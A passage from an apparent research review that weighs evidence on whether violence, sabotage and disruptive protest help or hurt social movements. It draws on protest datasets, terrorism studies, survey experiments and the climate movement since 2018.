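Chenoweth and Stephan classified the campaigns in NAVCO by their main method and identified violence largely by organised armed conflict, so a campaign could include riots, fights with police and property destruction and still count as nonviolent. The 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns therefore covers more than those that stayed peaceful throughout.

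*Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), by the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, examined this kind of unarmed violence and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 nondemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. They also studied the Egyptian uprising of 2011, which many people remember as peaceful. On 28 January 2011 crowds attacked police stations throughout the country, and the police largely withdrew from the streets. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

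In Egypt the violence probably helped, because it disabled the force that was trying to clear the protesters. The wider correlation is harder to interpret, because riots tend to break out when a government is already losing control, and they often accompany huge peaceful crowds that could have forced the same reforms. The success in Egypt also did not last, since the country had a military government again by the summer of 2013.

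In 2015 Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock tested the radical flank effect worldwide. They examined whether the 106 nonviolent campaigns in NAVCO did better or worse when an armed group was fighting for a similar cause at the same time. They found no direct effect. However, campaigns with an armed flank had fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to win, which suggests that armed flanks hurt campaigns indirectly.

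Chenoweth and Schock also compared pairs of cases, such as the failed Burmese uprising of 1988 and the successful one in the Philippines, or South Africa's anti-apartheid campaigns of the 1950s and the 1980s. Mass movements won in the Philippines and South Africa even though communist guerrillas were fighting in the Philippines throughout the 1980s and the African National Congress had an armed wing. Chenoweth and Schock concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but seldom because of them.

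Their statistical result could be confounded, because armed groups may appear where repression is worst and people are already afraid to march. Chenoweth later separated armed from unarmed violence, and found that organised armed violence seems to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence are more ambiguous. A reform movement's fringe would be more likely to riot or damage property than to take up arms, so the finding on unarmed violence is more relevant.

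### Falling success rates since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. According to figures Chenoweth published in 2020, their success rate fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns have also become less successful.

Better records could explain part of this fall. If historians missed many failed nonviolent campaigns in the past, and smartphones and online news now capture nearly all of them, the recorded success rate would drop even if the true rate had not changed. But steadily improving records should produce a steady decline, and the best recent study found a rise followed by a fall.

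For that study, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, examined transitions to democracy between 1900 and 2019. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ(t) × M + controls

Here p is the probability that a nondemocratic country becomes a democracy in a given year. M is 1 if a campaign for democracy with at least 1,000 participants was under way that year or had ended within the previous two years. The controls are income, population and how long the country had been undemocratic. The effect of protest, θ(t), can change from year to year, though earlier researchers had assumed it was constant.

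Dahl and colleagues found no detectable effect for most of the twentieth century. The effect became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and faded by about 2014. More than 20 successful campaigns would have had to fail before the peak flattened noticeably, so a few famous revolutions do not explain it. The later decline is less certain, because about ten more successes after 2010 would have removed much of it.

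Chenoweth and Stephan's data from 1900 to 2006 therefore include the two best decades on record. Their average would probably have overestimated a campaign's chance of success in 2015.

Primarily violent campaigns had no systematic association with transitions to democracy in any period. Transition to democracy is a narrower measure of success than NAVCO's, since an insurgency for independence can win without creating a democracy. Before the 1980s, protest made rulers more likely to fall, but dictators often replaced them, as in Ethiopia in 1974. After about 2010, even the link between protest and the fall of rulers disappeared.

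Nobody has a convincing explanation for the decline. In *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl report that changes in campaign size, the diversity of participants, leadership and state repression do not match the rise and fall, though their measures of these factors are crude. They suggest that governments may have become better at targeted repression, and that the international climate has changed. Western countries pressed for democracy after the Cold War but have since often preferred stability, while autocracies now support one another with money and technology.

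The data stop in 2019, and protesters have won important victories since then. Student protests forced out Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in 2024, and nearly two years of student-led protest in Serbia ended in an electoral defeat for Aleksandar Vučić. Rudolfsen and Dahl think protests may be starting to succeed more often again, but they are not certain.

### Terrorism

Most of the violent campaigns in these datasets were insurgencies with hundreds or thousands of fighters, and some controlled territory. A small group of activists who turn to violence on the edge of a reform movement, as Direct Action did in Toronto, has neither that many fighters nor any territory. It is more like a terrorist group, which attacks civilians to frighten a wider public or its government into political change. Researchers have studied separately how often terrorism works.

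Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) covers 28 groups that the United States had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. Abrahms judged that they had achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Hezbollah accounted for two, the departure of international peacekeepers from Lebanon in 1984 and of Israeli forces in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which they had lost by 2009.

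All three successes came from groups that attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. Abrahms's explanation is that people who see a group killing civilians infer that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it actually demands, so they see no point in making concessions. The same reasoning could apply to a reform movement with a modest demand and a fringe that kills people.

The 7% is less informative than it looks, because Abrahms had no comparison group. Many of the 28 groups had nearly impossible goals, such as destroying a state, and might have failed by any method. American officials also had their own reasons for putting groups on the list.

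*How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the American research institute RAND, used a much broader sample of 648 groups that were active between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active.

| How the 268 groups ended | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Joined the political process | 43% |
| Police and intelligence work | 40% |
| Achieved their goals | 10% |
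| Military force | 7% |

About 27 groups won, or 4% of all 648. Some of the groups that entered politics presumably won concessions first, so 10% may understate how many gained something. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. A violent fringe of a few dozen people would be about the size of the least successful groups in the sample.

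Studies that score groups on their main goals will miss smaller victories, which are the kind a reform movement would seek. ETA's killings at Lemóniz, for example, stopped work on a nuclear station, but ETA still counts as a failure in such studies because it dissolved in 2018 without winning Basque independence.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes the comparison that Abrahms lacked, between rebel groups that used terrorism and those that did not. It covers about a hundred groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and defines terrorism as systematically attacking civilians at random. The groups that used terrorism were less likely to win or to obtain a negotiated settlement, though their wars lasted longer. Terrorism therefore seems to help rebels survive without helping them win. Weak groups may turn to terrorism because they are already losing, which would produce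 a similar pattern, but Fortna took differences in strength into account. All of these groups were already fighting a war, so the study can't show how terrorism would affect a reform movement that gave up peaceful methods to use it.

The strongest dissent comes from the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), they combined surveys of Jewish Israelis between 1988 and 2006 with records of where Palestinian attacks took place. People in areas with more attacks became more willing to give up territory, and the change was larger among groups that traditionally leaned right. Beyond a certain number of attacks, further violence made people less willing to compromise.

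Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased the vote for right-wing parties, but those parties had themselves moved towards accepting concessions. A vote for the right therefore signalled less opposition to concessions in 2006 than it had in 1988. A researcher who looked only at election results would have seen a backlash and drawn the opposite conclusion, that attacks had hardened Israeli opinion against concessions. Studies that judge riots or sabotage by votes for a party could be misleading in the same way if the parties change their positions in response.

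This is better evidence of cause and effect than a worldwide count, because it compares people in the same country who faced different levels of violence. But its measure of success is much easier to meet than Abrahms's or Fortna's. Israelis became more open to a Palestinian state, but the attacks did not produce one. Gould and Klor did not test whether nonviolent pressure would have moved Israeli opinion further.

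## Experiments on how the public reacts to protest tactics

Because researchers can't randomly assign tactics to real movements, they randomly assign what people read about them. In a typical experiment, several hundred people recruited online read a short news report about a protest group. The group's name, size and demands are the same in every report, but half the participants read that its members marched to a company's offices and half read that they smashed the office windows. Participants then rate the group, its cause and sometimes a more moderate group with the same aims. They may also say whether they would join a protest or give money.

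Because the reports are assigned at random, the two halves of the sample should be alike in politics, age and temperament, so a clear gap in their ratings probably comes from the tactic. Random assignment removes the selection effects that are a problem for the worldwide counts of campaigns. But the experiment measures only how people react to a few paragraphs about a protest that hasn't affected their lives.

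### The average effect

Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, with 4,598 participants in all. On average, people supported nonviolent movements more than violent ones, with an effect size of d = 0.25. This measure is the gap between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual ratings vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

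If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.6, a d of 0.25 is a gap of 0.4 points. A randomly chosen reader of the peaceful report would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the other report about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference.

This gap could mean that peaceful protest wins support, that violence loses it, or both. In the studies that also had a baseline group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help the movement by d = 0.17 relative to that group, and violence changed it by only −0.03. The 95% confidence interval for violence, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −0.19 to 0.12. On the seven-point scale above, that is anything from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.2. The benefit of nonviolence is uncertain too, because chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about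 9% of the time. The evidence that people prefer peaceful movements to violent ones is therefore better than the evidence that either tactic changes how much support a movement already had.

The average also leaves out the distinctions that matter most to activists. Orazani and colleagues counted road blockades and peaceful occupations as nonviolent, along with petitions and voting, because none of these is meant to harm people or property. Their result therefore cannot be used to compare lawful protest with disruptive nonviolent action, or property destruction with violence against people. Earlier studies had reported effects ranging from 0.04 to 0.43.

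Published studies in the meta-analysis had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for unpublished ones such as dissertations. Journals may prefer striking results, which would lead readers who see only published work to overestimate the advantage of nonviolence. However, the difference between published and unpublished studies disappeared once Orazani and colleagues accounted for the kinds of protest each study described.

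People's preference for nonviolence extends beyond a few Western countries. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Sirianne Dahlum and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in the autumn of 2019 and found that nonviolent tactics strongly increased support relative to violent ones. Respondents preferred nonviolence mainly because they thought it was right, and less because they thought it would work. A movement that needs popular support may therefore lose it by doing something people consider wrong, even if the act would otherwise have been effective.

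Psyche's *Most protests fail. What are activists doing right when they win?* reports on an experiment in which participants donated $15 to $20 less, on average, to movements described as violent.

### The activist's dilemma

In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff compared moderate protests with more extreme ones, which included blocking highways and vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In every experiment, people supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its cause less. The effects were largely the same whatever the participants' politics.

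Feinberg and his co-authors suggest this happened because readers considered the extreme acts immoral and so identified less with the people who committed them. The dilemma in the title is that the same acts may also help a movement get attention and pressure institutions.

Whether a movement faces this dilemma depends on what it could do instead. Orazani and colleagues cite this work as an example of experiments without a control group. Such experiments can show that a blockade wins less support than a march, but not that it leaves the movement less popular than before. A large organisation that could fill a city square would give up valuable public support by blocking a road instead, but a group of twenty people whose march no newspaper would cover might give up very little.

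Experiments that measure support for concessions have produced a different result. *Disrupting the System Constructively* (2021), a set of studies led by the psychologist Eric Shuman, found that disruptive nonviolent action increased support for concessions among the people most resistant to the protesters' demands. The effect seemed to depend on what the researchers call constructive disruption, in which a protest causes enough trouble that people want it to stop, but the protesters still seem reasonable and willing to stop if their demands are met.

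These findings are compatible, because a commuter stuck behind a blockade can dislike the protesters more and still want the government to settle with them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff mostly measured how people felt about the protesters, while Shuman's team measured whether people wanted the government to settle. As Shuman and colleagues acknowledge in their later review, few researchers have measured both in the same study. Until more do, we can't say how often disruption wins a concession without losing supporters the movement will need later.

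The same review describes an experiment in which participants read about a climate protest that was lawful, disruptive or violent. The lawful version raised support the most, but only among Democrats and independents. Republicans apparently did not respond to even the mildest protest, so disruption may do little harm to a climate group's efforts to win them over, though it could still put off the group's existing sympathisers.

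Outside the laboratory, Shuman and colleagues report that conservatives supported the policy goals of the Black Lives Matter movement more if they lived in places that had both peaceful and violent protests in 2020. This held only in relatively liberal counties. Protests also did not turn violent at random, and conservatives in liberal counties may differ from other conservatives to begin with.

### Radical flanks in the laboratory

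An extreme group can lose support while helping its moderate allies. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this with 2,772 participants in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. The researchers attributed the result to contrast, since the moderate group seemed less radical next to a more radical one.

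Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea independently in *The Radical Flank*. In each of their two studies, participants read about a larger group and a smaller one. Both were peaceful, both were violent, or the larger was peaceful and the smaller violent. The larger group's description was the same whenever it was peaceful, and the smaller group's was the same whenever it was violent, so any change in how people rated the same description came from the group it was paired with.

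| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 485 in Britain | 455 in the United States |
| Demand | More sustainable food at university events | A local ban on fracking |
| What the radicals did | Harassed people and injured a security guard | Rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property |
| Support for the moderates, beside radicals rather than a second peaceful group | Higher, d = 0.50 | Slightly higher, d = 0.16, not significant |
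| Support for the radicals, beside moderates rather than a second violent group | Slightly lower, d = 0.19, not significant | Lower, d = 0.54 |

The contrast mainly helped the moderates in the first study and mainly hurt the radicals in the second. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the second study's article may have encouraged readers to take sides against the radicals, because it alone mentioned that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics. But the studies also differed in country, cause and type of violence, so this explanation is a guess. When the researchers adjusted for how each participant rated the other group, both effects appeared in both studies.

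Two results fit the contrast explanation poorly. In Study 1, people supported the moderates more when the other group was violent, but also rated them as slightly more extreme. In Study 2, the presence of radicals did not change how extreme the moderates seemed. If the moderates benefited from contrast here, it was probably because people felt closer to them, not because they looked milder.

Neither study found the damage to moderates that many activists fear, but that doesn't show that the radicals helped the movement overall. In Study 1, replacing a peaceful second group with a violent one raised average support for the first group by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale but lowered support for the second by 1.5. In Study 2, support for the first group rose by 0.3 points and support for the second fell by 1.6. These results might reassure a movement that already has a violent fringe.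 A movement that could choose between a second peaceful group and a violent one would usually do better with the peaceful one, at least if it wanted people to join and donate.

The studies also never compared a movement with a radical flank to one with only one group. In Study 2, the researchers asked about the movement as a whole, and the answers did not vary with the tactics. But the article described only two separate groups, so people may not have understood the question.

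### Donations and the tone of news reports

People can say they would join a protest without giving anything up, so Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, measured what people did with money they had earned. They paid 1,907 British participants up to £2 for counting zeros in grids of digits. Each participant then read one report about climate activists, which described either moderate or radical behaviour in either a neutral or a negative tone. Afterwards, participants chose how much of the money to give to a climate charity, and on average they gave 22%.

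People who read a neutral report gave 22.9%, and those who read a negative one gave 20.2%. The difference of 2.6 percentage points has a confidence interval from just below zero to 5.3, so it is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.052). Hostile coverage may well reduce donations a little, but the experiment does not establish this.

The activists' behaviour made even less difference. Donations averaged 22.1% after a report of moderate behaviour and 20.9% after a report of radical behaviour, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yet participants clearly disapproved of the radical behaviour. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated its acceptability at 42 and its effectiveness at 34, compared with 58 and 45 for the moderate behaviour.

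This suggests that people can think badly of climate activists without abandoning the cause, whereas Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff usually found that support for the cause fell too. One possible reason is that a climate charity is separate from the activists, so people can give to it without endorsing them. Many participants had probably also made up their minds about climate change long before the experiment, and one report was unlikely to change their views.

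The result doesn't rule out some harm to the cause, because the experiment could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about four percentage points, nearly a fifth of the average donation. Participants also saw less difference between the two kinds of behaviour than the labels suggest. They rated the radical version 70 and the moderate one 54 on a scale of radicalness from 0 to 100.

Bechtoldt and colleagues also found that participants who considered the activists' behaviour unacceptable or ineffective gave less. Disapproval may have reduced donations, but participants rated the activists after deciding what to give, so some may have been justifying their decision.

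### Who protests, and what they tried first

People judge the same protest differently depending on who is protesting. In experiments in the United States and Israel, Manekin and Mitts (2022) described identical nonviolent protests by members of an ethnic majority or minority. People saw the minority's protest as more violent and as needing more policing. In another experiment, during the American racial justice protests of June 2020, people regarded white protesters as less violent than black protesters with the same goals.

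A minority may therefore get less credit for staying peaceful, which could help explain why nonviolent campaigns by excluded groups succeed less often. This does not make violence a better choice for them. An attack may confirm people's existing suspicion that a group is violent, and the experiments did not test whether a group already under suspicion loses more or less by turning to violence.

Public support for violence also depends on a movement's history. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, ran four experiments with about 450 people in each. In the first three, which described imaginary movements in Bhutan and Britain, participants were more willing to support violence if the movement had already tried nonviolence and failed. Many people seem to apply something like a rule of last resort. This finding agrees with Farrer and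 Klein's view that voters forgive sabotage more readily after peaceful politics has failed, and the experiments are stronger evidence for it than Farrer and Klein's election data.

However, participants who became more willing to support violence did not necessarily support it. The researchers also told participants that nonviolence had failed. In a real dispute, opponents would deny this, and a government could point to talks under way or a bill before parliament. A movement that thinks it has exhausted peaceful methods may find that most of the public disagrees.

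### What a news report cannot reproduce

In an experiment, every participant reads about the protest. Outside the laboratory, editors choose what to cover, and Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests attracted less interest when they met no violence. Suppose a march wins over four of every hundred people who hear about it, and a blockade wins over only one. If 2% of the country hears about the march and 40% hears about the blockade, the blockade gains five times as many supporters. But if the blockade instead loses one supporter for every hundred people who hear about it, it loses five times as many supporters as the march gains. Publicity multiplies a tactic's effect, whether good or bad, so small errors in an experiment's estimate can matter a great deal.

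These experiments also fail to capture fear. People reading about an imaginary riot on a screen do not worry about getting home safely or losing the family shop. Fear can turn people against a movement, but it can also make them give in. At Lemóniz, Basques marched in large numbers against ETA's murder of the chief engineer, while work at the nuclear station largely stopped. An experiment on public opinion would have measured the public's revulsion but not the company's retreat.

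Officials and executives rarely take part in these experiments, though they often have more say than the public over a movement's outcome. Shuman and colleagues cite two studies of real movements in which a violent flank made governments more likely to grant concessions or movements more likely to reach their goals. Dasch and colleagues cite one of the same studies as finding that governments were also more likely to repress both radicals and moderates. Violence was not randomly assigned in either study, so the findings could partly reflect the kinds of dispute that produce violent groups. But they are a reason not to judge a movement's political effect only by its loss of popularity.

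Most experiments also show people a single report and question them within minutes. A real campaign may block roads every week for a year, and people might grow angrier each time, or they might get used to it and stop paying attention. Bechtoldt and colleagues say that their own small effects may reflect this one-time exposure, and that further research is needed to show whether repetition makes the effects larger or smaller. During long campaigns, police also adapt, and newspapers lose interest in a tactic once it becomes routine.

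In one study, researchers used software to identify violence in pictures that people had posted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. According to Shuman and colleagues, more violence by protesters predicted lower attendance at later protests. This fits the experiments on willingness to join and suggests that violence can reduce attendance, though violent protests may also occur when a movement is already shrinking.

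### Natural experiments on peaceful protest

Natural experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure how people behave after real protests. In 2025 Michael Dickens reviewed five of them, most of which used rain to compare places with larger and smaller protests. The five were Wasow's study of the 1968 riots and studies of the four mainly peaceful protests in the table. The estimates show how much higher each outcome was where the weather favoured the protest. A placebo test repeats the analysis with the weather on dates without a protest, and should usually find no effect.

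| Protest | Outcome | Estimated difference | Placebo test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending | 0.9 points | Passed |
| Tea Party rallies, 2009 | Republican vote share | 1.6 points | Passed |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | 2.5 points | None |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | 2.7 points | Failed |

The most thorough test comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues found that rain on the day of the rallies predicted the vote more strongly than rain on almost any of 627 other dates. The rallies raised Republican votes without reducing Democratic ones, so they seem to have persuaded sympathisers to vote rather than converted opponents. This matches the experimental finding that lawful protest works best on people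 who already agree.

In the Women's March study, rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. This method is legitimate, but the added complexity makes mistakes harder to spot.

The Black Lives Matter study failed its placebo test badly. It tested nine other periods, and in six of them the weather "predicted" the vote at the usual level of significance. The weather in the two weeks from 29 April had almost as large an apparent effect as the weather during the protests, although the police murder of George Floyd, which set off the protests, did not happen until 25 May. The study suggests that a wet spring often leads into a wet early summer, so the earlier rain may stand in for the later rain. The pattern could equally mean that wet and dry places were diverging politically for other reasons. Dickens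 left the study out of the main average.

The other three studies give an average gain of 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Dickens also calculated the effect per protester from the two studies that allowed it. If an extra 0.1% of a county's residents joined a protest, the favoured side's vote share rose by about 1.2 points. This estimate seems high, and it assumes that good weather helped only by bringing out more marchers, though sunshine may also have made the events livelier and improved the news pictures. Adding the Black Lives Matter study reduces the figure to about 0.8 points.

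Publication bias could also affect these results, since researchers who find that rain on a protest day predicted nothing may never publish the finding. To gauge the possible effect, Dickens added one imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The average gain fell by half, to 0.8 points, and was barely significant. Dickens still gave a 90% chance that protests work in at least some contexts. Dickens had donated to an American group that organises protests for a pause in AI development, and disclosed wanting to find that protests work.

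That conclusion is reasonable, but the three studies behind it measure somewhat different things. Two concern votes for different kinds of candidate, cast within a couple of years of the protests, while the Earth Day figure comes from opinion surveys taken years after the event.

Dickens also compared the peaceful protests with Wasow's estimate that the 1968 riots lowered the Democratic vote share among white voters by more than five points. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the riots followed an assassination, and the peaceful protests took place in other decades and for other causes, so the two differ in more than tactics. The comparison also leaves out disruptive nonviolent action, because the peaceful protests were almost entirely lawful. They were nationwide events with demands that millions of Americans already shared, which makes them a poor guide for a small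 group with an unfamiliar cause.

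## The climate movement since 2018

The rainfall studies of peaceful protest mostly cover huge, lawful events. Many climate groups founded since 2018 have instead used disruptive nonviolent action, sometimes with only a few dozen people. Some of their founders chose this tactic after reading research on earlier movements. The groups' record provides evidence about a tactic that the rainfall studies left out, and it shows what can go wrong when activists apply findings from one kind of movement to another.

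### Extinction Rebellion and the 3.5% rule

Extinction Rebellion (XR) launched in Britain in late 2018 and demanded that the country reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025. In April 2019 its supporters occupied parts of central London for about two weeks, and many sought arrest.

XR's founders based this plan largely on Chenoweth and Stephan's worldwide count of campaigns. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews 2020) collects examples of how XR presented that work. The American branch wrote on its website that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5% of the population joins in sustained resistance. Notes for XR's public talk gave a figure of only 1–3%. Roger Hallam, one of the founders, acknowledged that this would be a first for a Western democracy, but called it "social scientifically illiterate" to say that it wouldn't happen.

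Matthews, who belonged to XR in New Zealand, objected that the data include no campaigns for social change in Western liberal democracies. The data contain no nonviolent campaign of any kind from Britain, the United States, France or New Zealand. Chenoweth had said in a 2016 radio interview that nobody yet knew whether such campaigns for social change had similar success rates.

The difference matters because a dictator facing mass protest may fall within days if soldiers and officials stop obeying, while an elected government can check in the polls what the other 96.5% of the population think and wait for the next election. Matthews adds that democracies have more ways to absorb a movement, such as granting some of its demands or offering its leaders official posts. Oscar Berglund, a policy researcher at the University of Bristol, pointed out in 2019 that XR was trying to get 3.5% of people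 onto the streets rather than persuade 51% that it was right.

On 27 September 2019, about 170,000 people in New Zealand, 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike. That November, Parliament passed a law to cut net emissions of most greenhouse gases to zero by 2050, but the government had introduced the bill in May, before the strike. The 3.5% rule is also about sustained resistance, and the strike lasted a single day, so this case neither confirms nor refutes the rule.

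XR never came near the threshold, which in Britain is more than two million people. By 2023 it had turned to lawful mass protest. Its biggest event, "The Big One" in April 2023, drew 30,000 people to Parliament Square, according to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* That is about 0.04% of the population.

XR was much better at getting attention. British newspapers and magazines mentioned it more than 4,000 times in April 2019 (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*). Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June the government made net zero by 2050 a legal target. The protests may have hastened both decisions. But ministers had asked their official advisers to review the target in October 2018, before XR's launch, and they chose a date 25 years later than XR wanted. Britain's emissions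 had already been falling for decades, largely because its power stations burned less coal, so any effect on emissions is even harder to detect.

### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm thought XR had misread history in a different way. *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) argues that the climate movement had grown through three cycles of protest and stayed peaceful throughout, while governments failed to act. Malm points out that the movements it admired, those of abolitionists, suffragettes, civil rights marchers and opponents of apartheid, had not stayed peaceful. Each had a more confrontational flank, and he calls the version of history that leaves this out "sanitised". He concludes that the climate movement needs such a flank too, and that the urgency of the danger justifies destroying property that causes it, provided that nobody gets hurt. He thinks mass nonviolent action should still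 come first, and that sabotage should add to it but never replace it.

This argument combines two historical claims. The more modest one, that successful movements were rarely peaceful throughout, is largely correct. Earthbound Report (2022), summarising Malm, notes that XR's handbook mentions the suffragettes' hunger strikes but not their hundreds of arson attacks. QOSHE's *Blowing up Nonviolent Pipelines*, a partial defence of Malm, treats this claim as the main point of his book and argues that critics overlook it.

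The more ambitious claim is that violence helped these movements win. In *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (Martin, Christoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a forum of replies to the book, Isak Svensson objects that most large uprisings have some violence at their fringes. If nine in ten successful movements had a violent fringe, and so did nine in ten failures, the fringe would not explain why some succeeded and others failed.

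Malm's individual cases are mixed:

| Movement | Evidence that the violent flank helped | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British suffragettes | Ministers may have feared that attacks would resume after the war | The arson won no law while it lasted |
| American civil rights | Fear of riots may have contributed to the laws of 1964 and 1965 | Most riots came after those laws and seem to have driven away white voters |
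| Anti-apartheid | An armed wing may have made the government readier to negotiate | Mass protest and strikes also put heavy pressure on the government |

The suffragettes are probably Malm's weakest example. In *Forget the Pipelines*, Haynes argues that their attacks derailed the campaign for the vote, but the parliamentary record doesn't support so strong a claim. Haynes is more convincing on organisation. Malm wants sabotage to accompany a mass movement, but the suffragettes' attacks required secrecy, so few women took part. Haynes also notes that Malm mocks Gandhi for supporting Britain in the First World War, although the suffragette leaders also supported the war. This makes Malm inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether arson worked.

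Malm's critics also rely on doubtful comparisons. Svensson warns that violence shrinks participation, weakens alliances and makes soldiers and officials less likely to change sides. He cites a study in which decentralised movements that turned to violence won only 6.8% of their conflicts. Most of this evidence comes from uprisings against governments, as did the evidence that XR was wrong to rely on. The point about soldiers doesn't apply to a campaign against an oil company, which has no army. The point about participation applies best, since far more people will join a march than commit a crime that could send them to prison for years. Alexei Anisin, another contributor, calls for more research on riots and sabotage within mostly peaceful movements, because some studies suggest that these tactics help.

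Even if violence once worked, it might not work against fossil fuels. Malm describes joining a campaign that disabled SUVs in wealthy parts of Stockholm. Brian Martin observes in the same forum that Malm says many owners were furious but never reports whether any bought a smaller car. Haynes adds that most climate change would continue even if every SUV, yacht and private jet disappeared, so sabotage on this scale can matter only through its effect on politics.

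### How much sabotage there has been

Few activists have followed Malm's advice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) describes climate sabotage as rare and concentrated in rich countries. It discusses individual cases but doesn't count incidents, so it can't show whether sabotage is increasing.

In one of the most serious cases, two American activists burned six machines at a construction site for the Dakota Access Pipeline in Iowa in 2016. Oil began flowing through the pipeline in 2017, and courts later sentenced the activists to eight and six years in prison. In 2022 the German group Ende Gelände, better known for occupying coal mines, admitted damaging equipment at a gas terminal being built in Wilhelmshaven. The terminal opened that December.

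Activists in rich countries have more large polluters nearby and usually face less danger. Three people who defaced the London offices of an insurer linked to an East African oil pipeline received community service. In Uganda, soldiers allegedly abducted and beat Stephen Kwikiriza, who campaigned against the same pipeline. The concentration in rich countries is also partly due to the Carnegie study's definition, which excludes people who obstruct mines to protect their own land unless they explicitly mention the climate. Many such people live in poorer countries.

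The scholar Kevin Young, whom the study cites, argues that movements against slavery and for labour rights won by directly threatening the profits of a small elite. On this view, climate activists should pressure the people who control energy investment and worry less about winning majorities. The study's objection is that fossil fuels are part of nearly everyone's daily life, so sabotage large enough to reduce their use noticeably could raise energy prices and turn voters against climate policies that need to last for decades. Actual sabotage has been far too small to test either view, and global emissions have continued to rise.

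### Insulate Britain and the motorway survey

British activists who wanted to go further than XR mostly chose disruption over sabotage. Insulate Britain began blocking motorways in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. That November a court jailed nine members for breaking an injunction. Press coverage of home insulation increased, but in February 2022 the group admitted it had failed to win its demand.

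Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022 by many of the same people, demanded an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal. Its members had read Malm. According to Waging Nonviolence (2023), which interviewed twelve of them, the group began with trespass and sabotage against the oil industry and occupied fuel depots, then turned to actions that inconvenienced or shocked the public. In October 2022 two supporters threw soup over the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and from 7 to 11 November others stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing gantries above it.

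The research group Social Change Lab knew about the motorway protest in advance, so it could survey a representative sample of the British public just before the protest and question 1,415 of the same people again afterwards. It wanted to know whether a radical flank had helped a moderate group, Friends of the Earth. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The table gives average ratings.

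| Measure | Before | After | Did it rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | Yes |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | No |

The researchers compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so lasting differences between people, such as long-standing concern for the environment, can't explain the link. But everyone in Britain could hear about the protest, so the study had no unexposed comparison group. The COP27 climate summit also took place during those two weeks. Someone who began following climate news because of the summit might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth, even if the protest didn't influence their opinion.

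Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were the explanation, awareness of Just Stop Oil would have been linked to support for climate policies, and the group found no such link. This makes the summit a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Awareness is also hard to measure, since about 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation the researchers had invented.

The size of the link is modest too. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

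change in support = constant + 0.09 × change in awareness + error

Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Even if the link between awareness and support were entirely causal, this would have raised average support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points (0.09 × 0.21), roughly a third of the actual increase. The protest therefore can't explain the whole rise from 50.3% to 52.9%.

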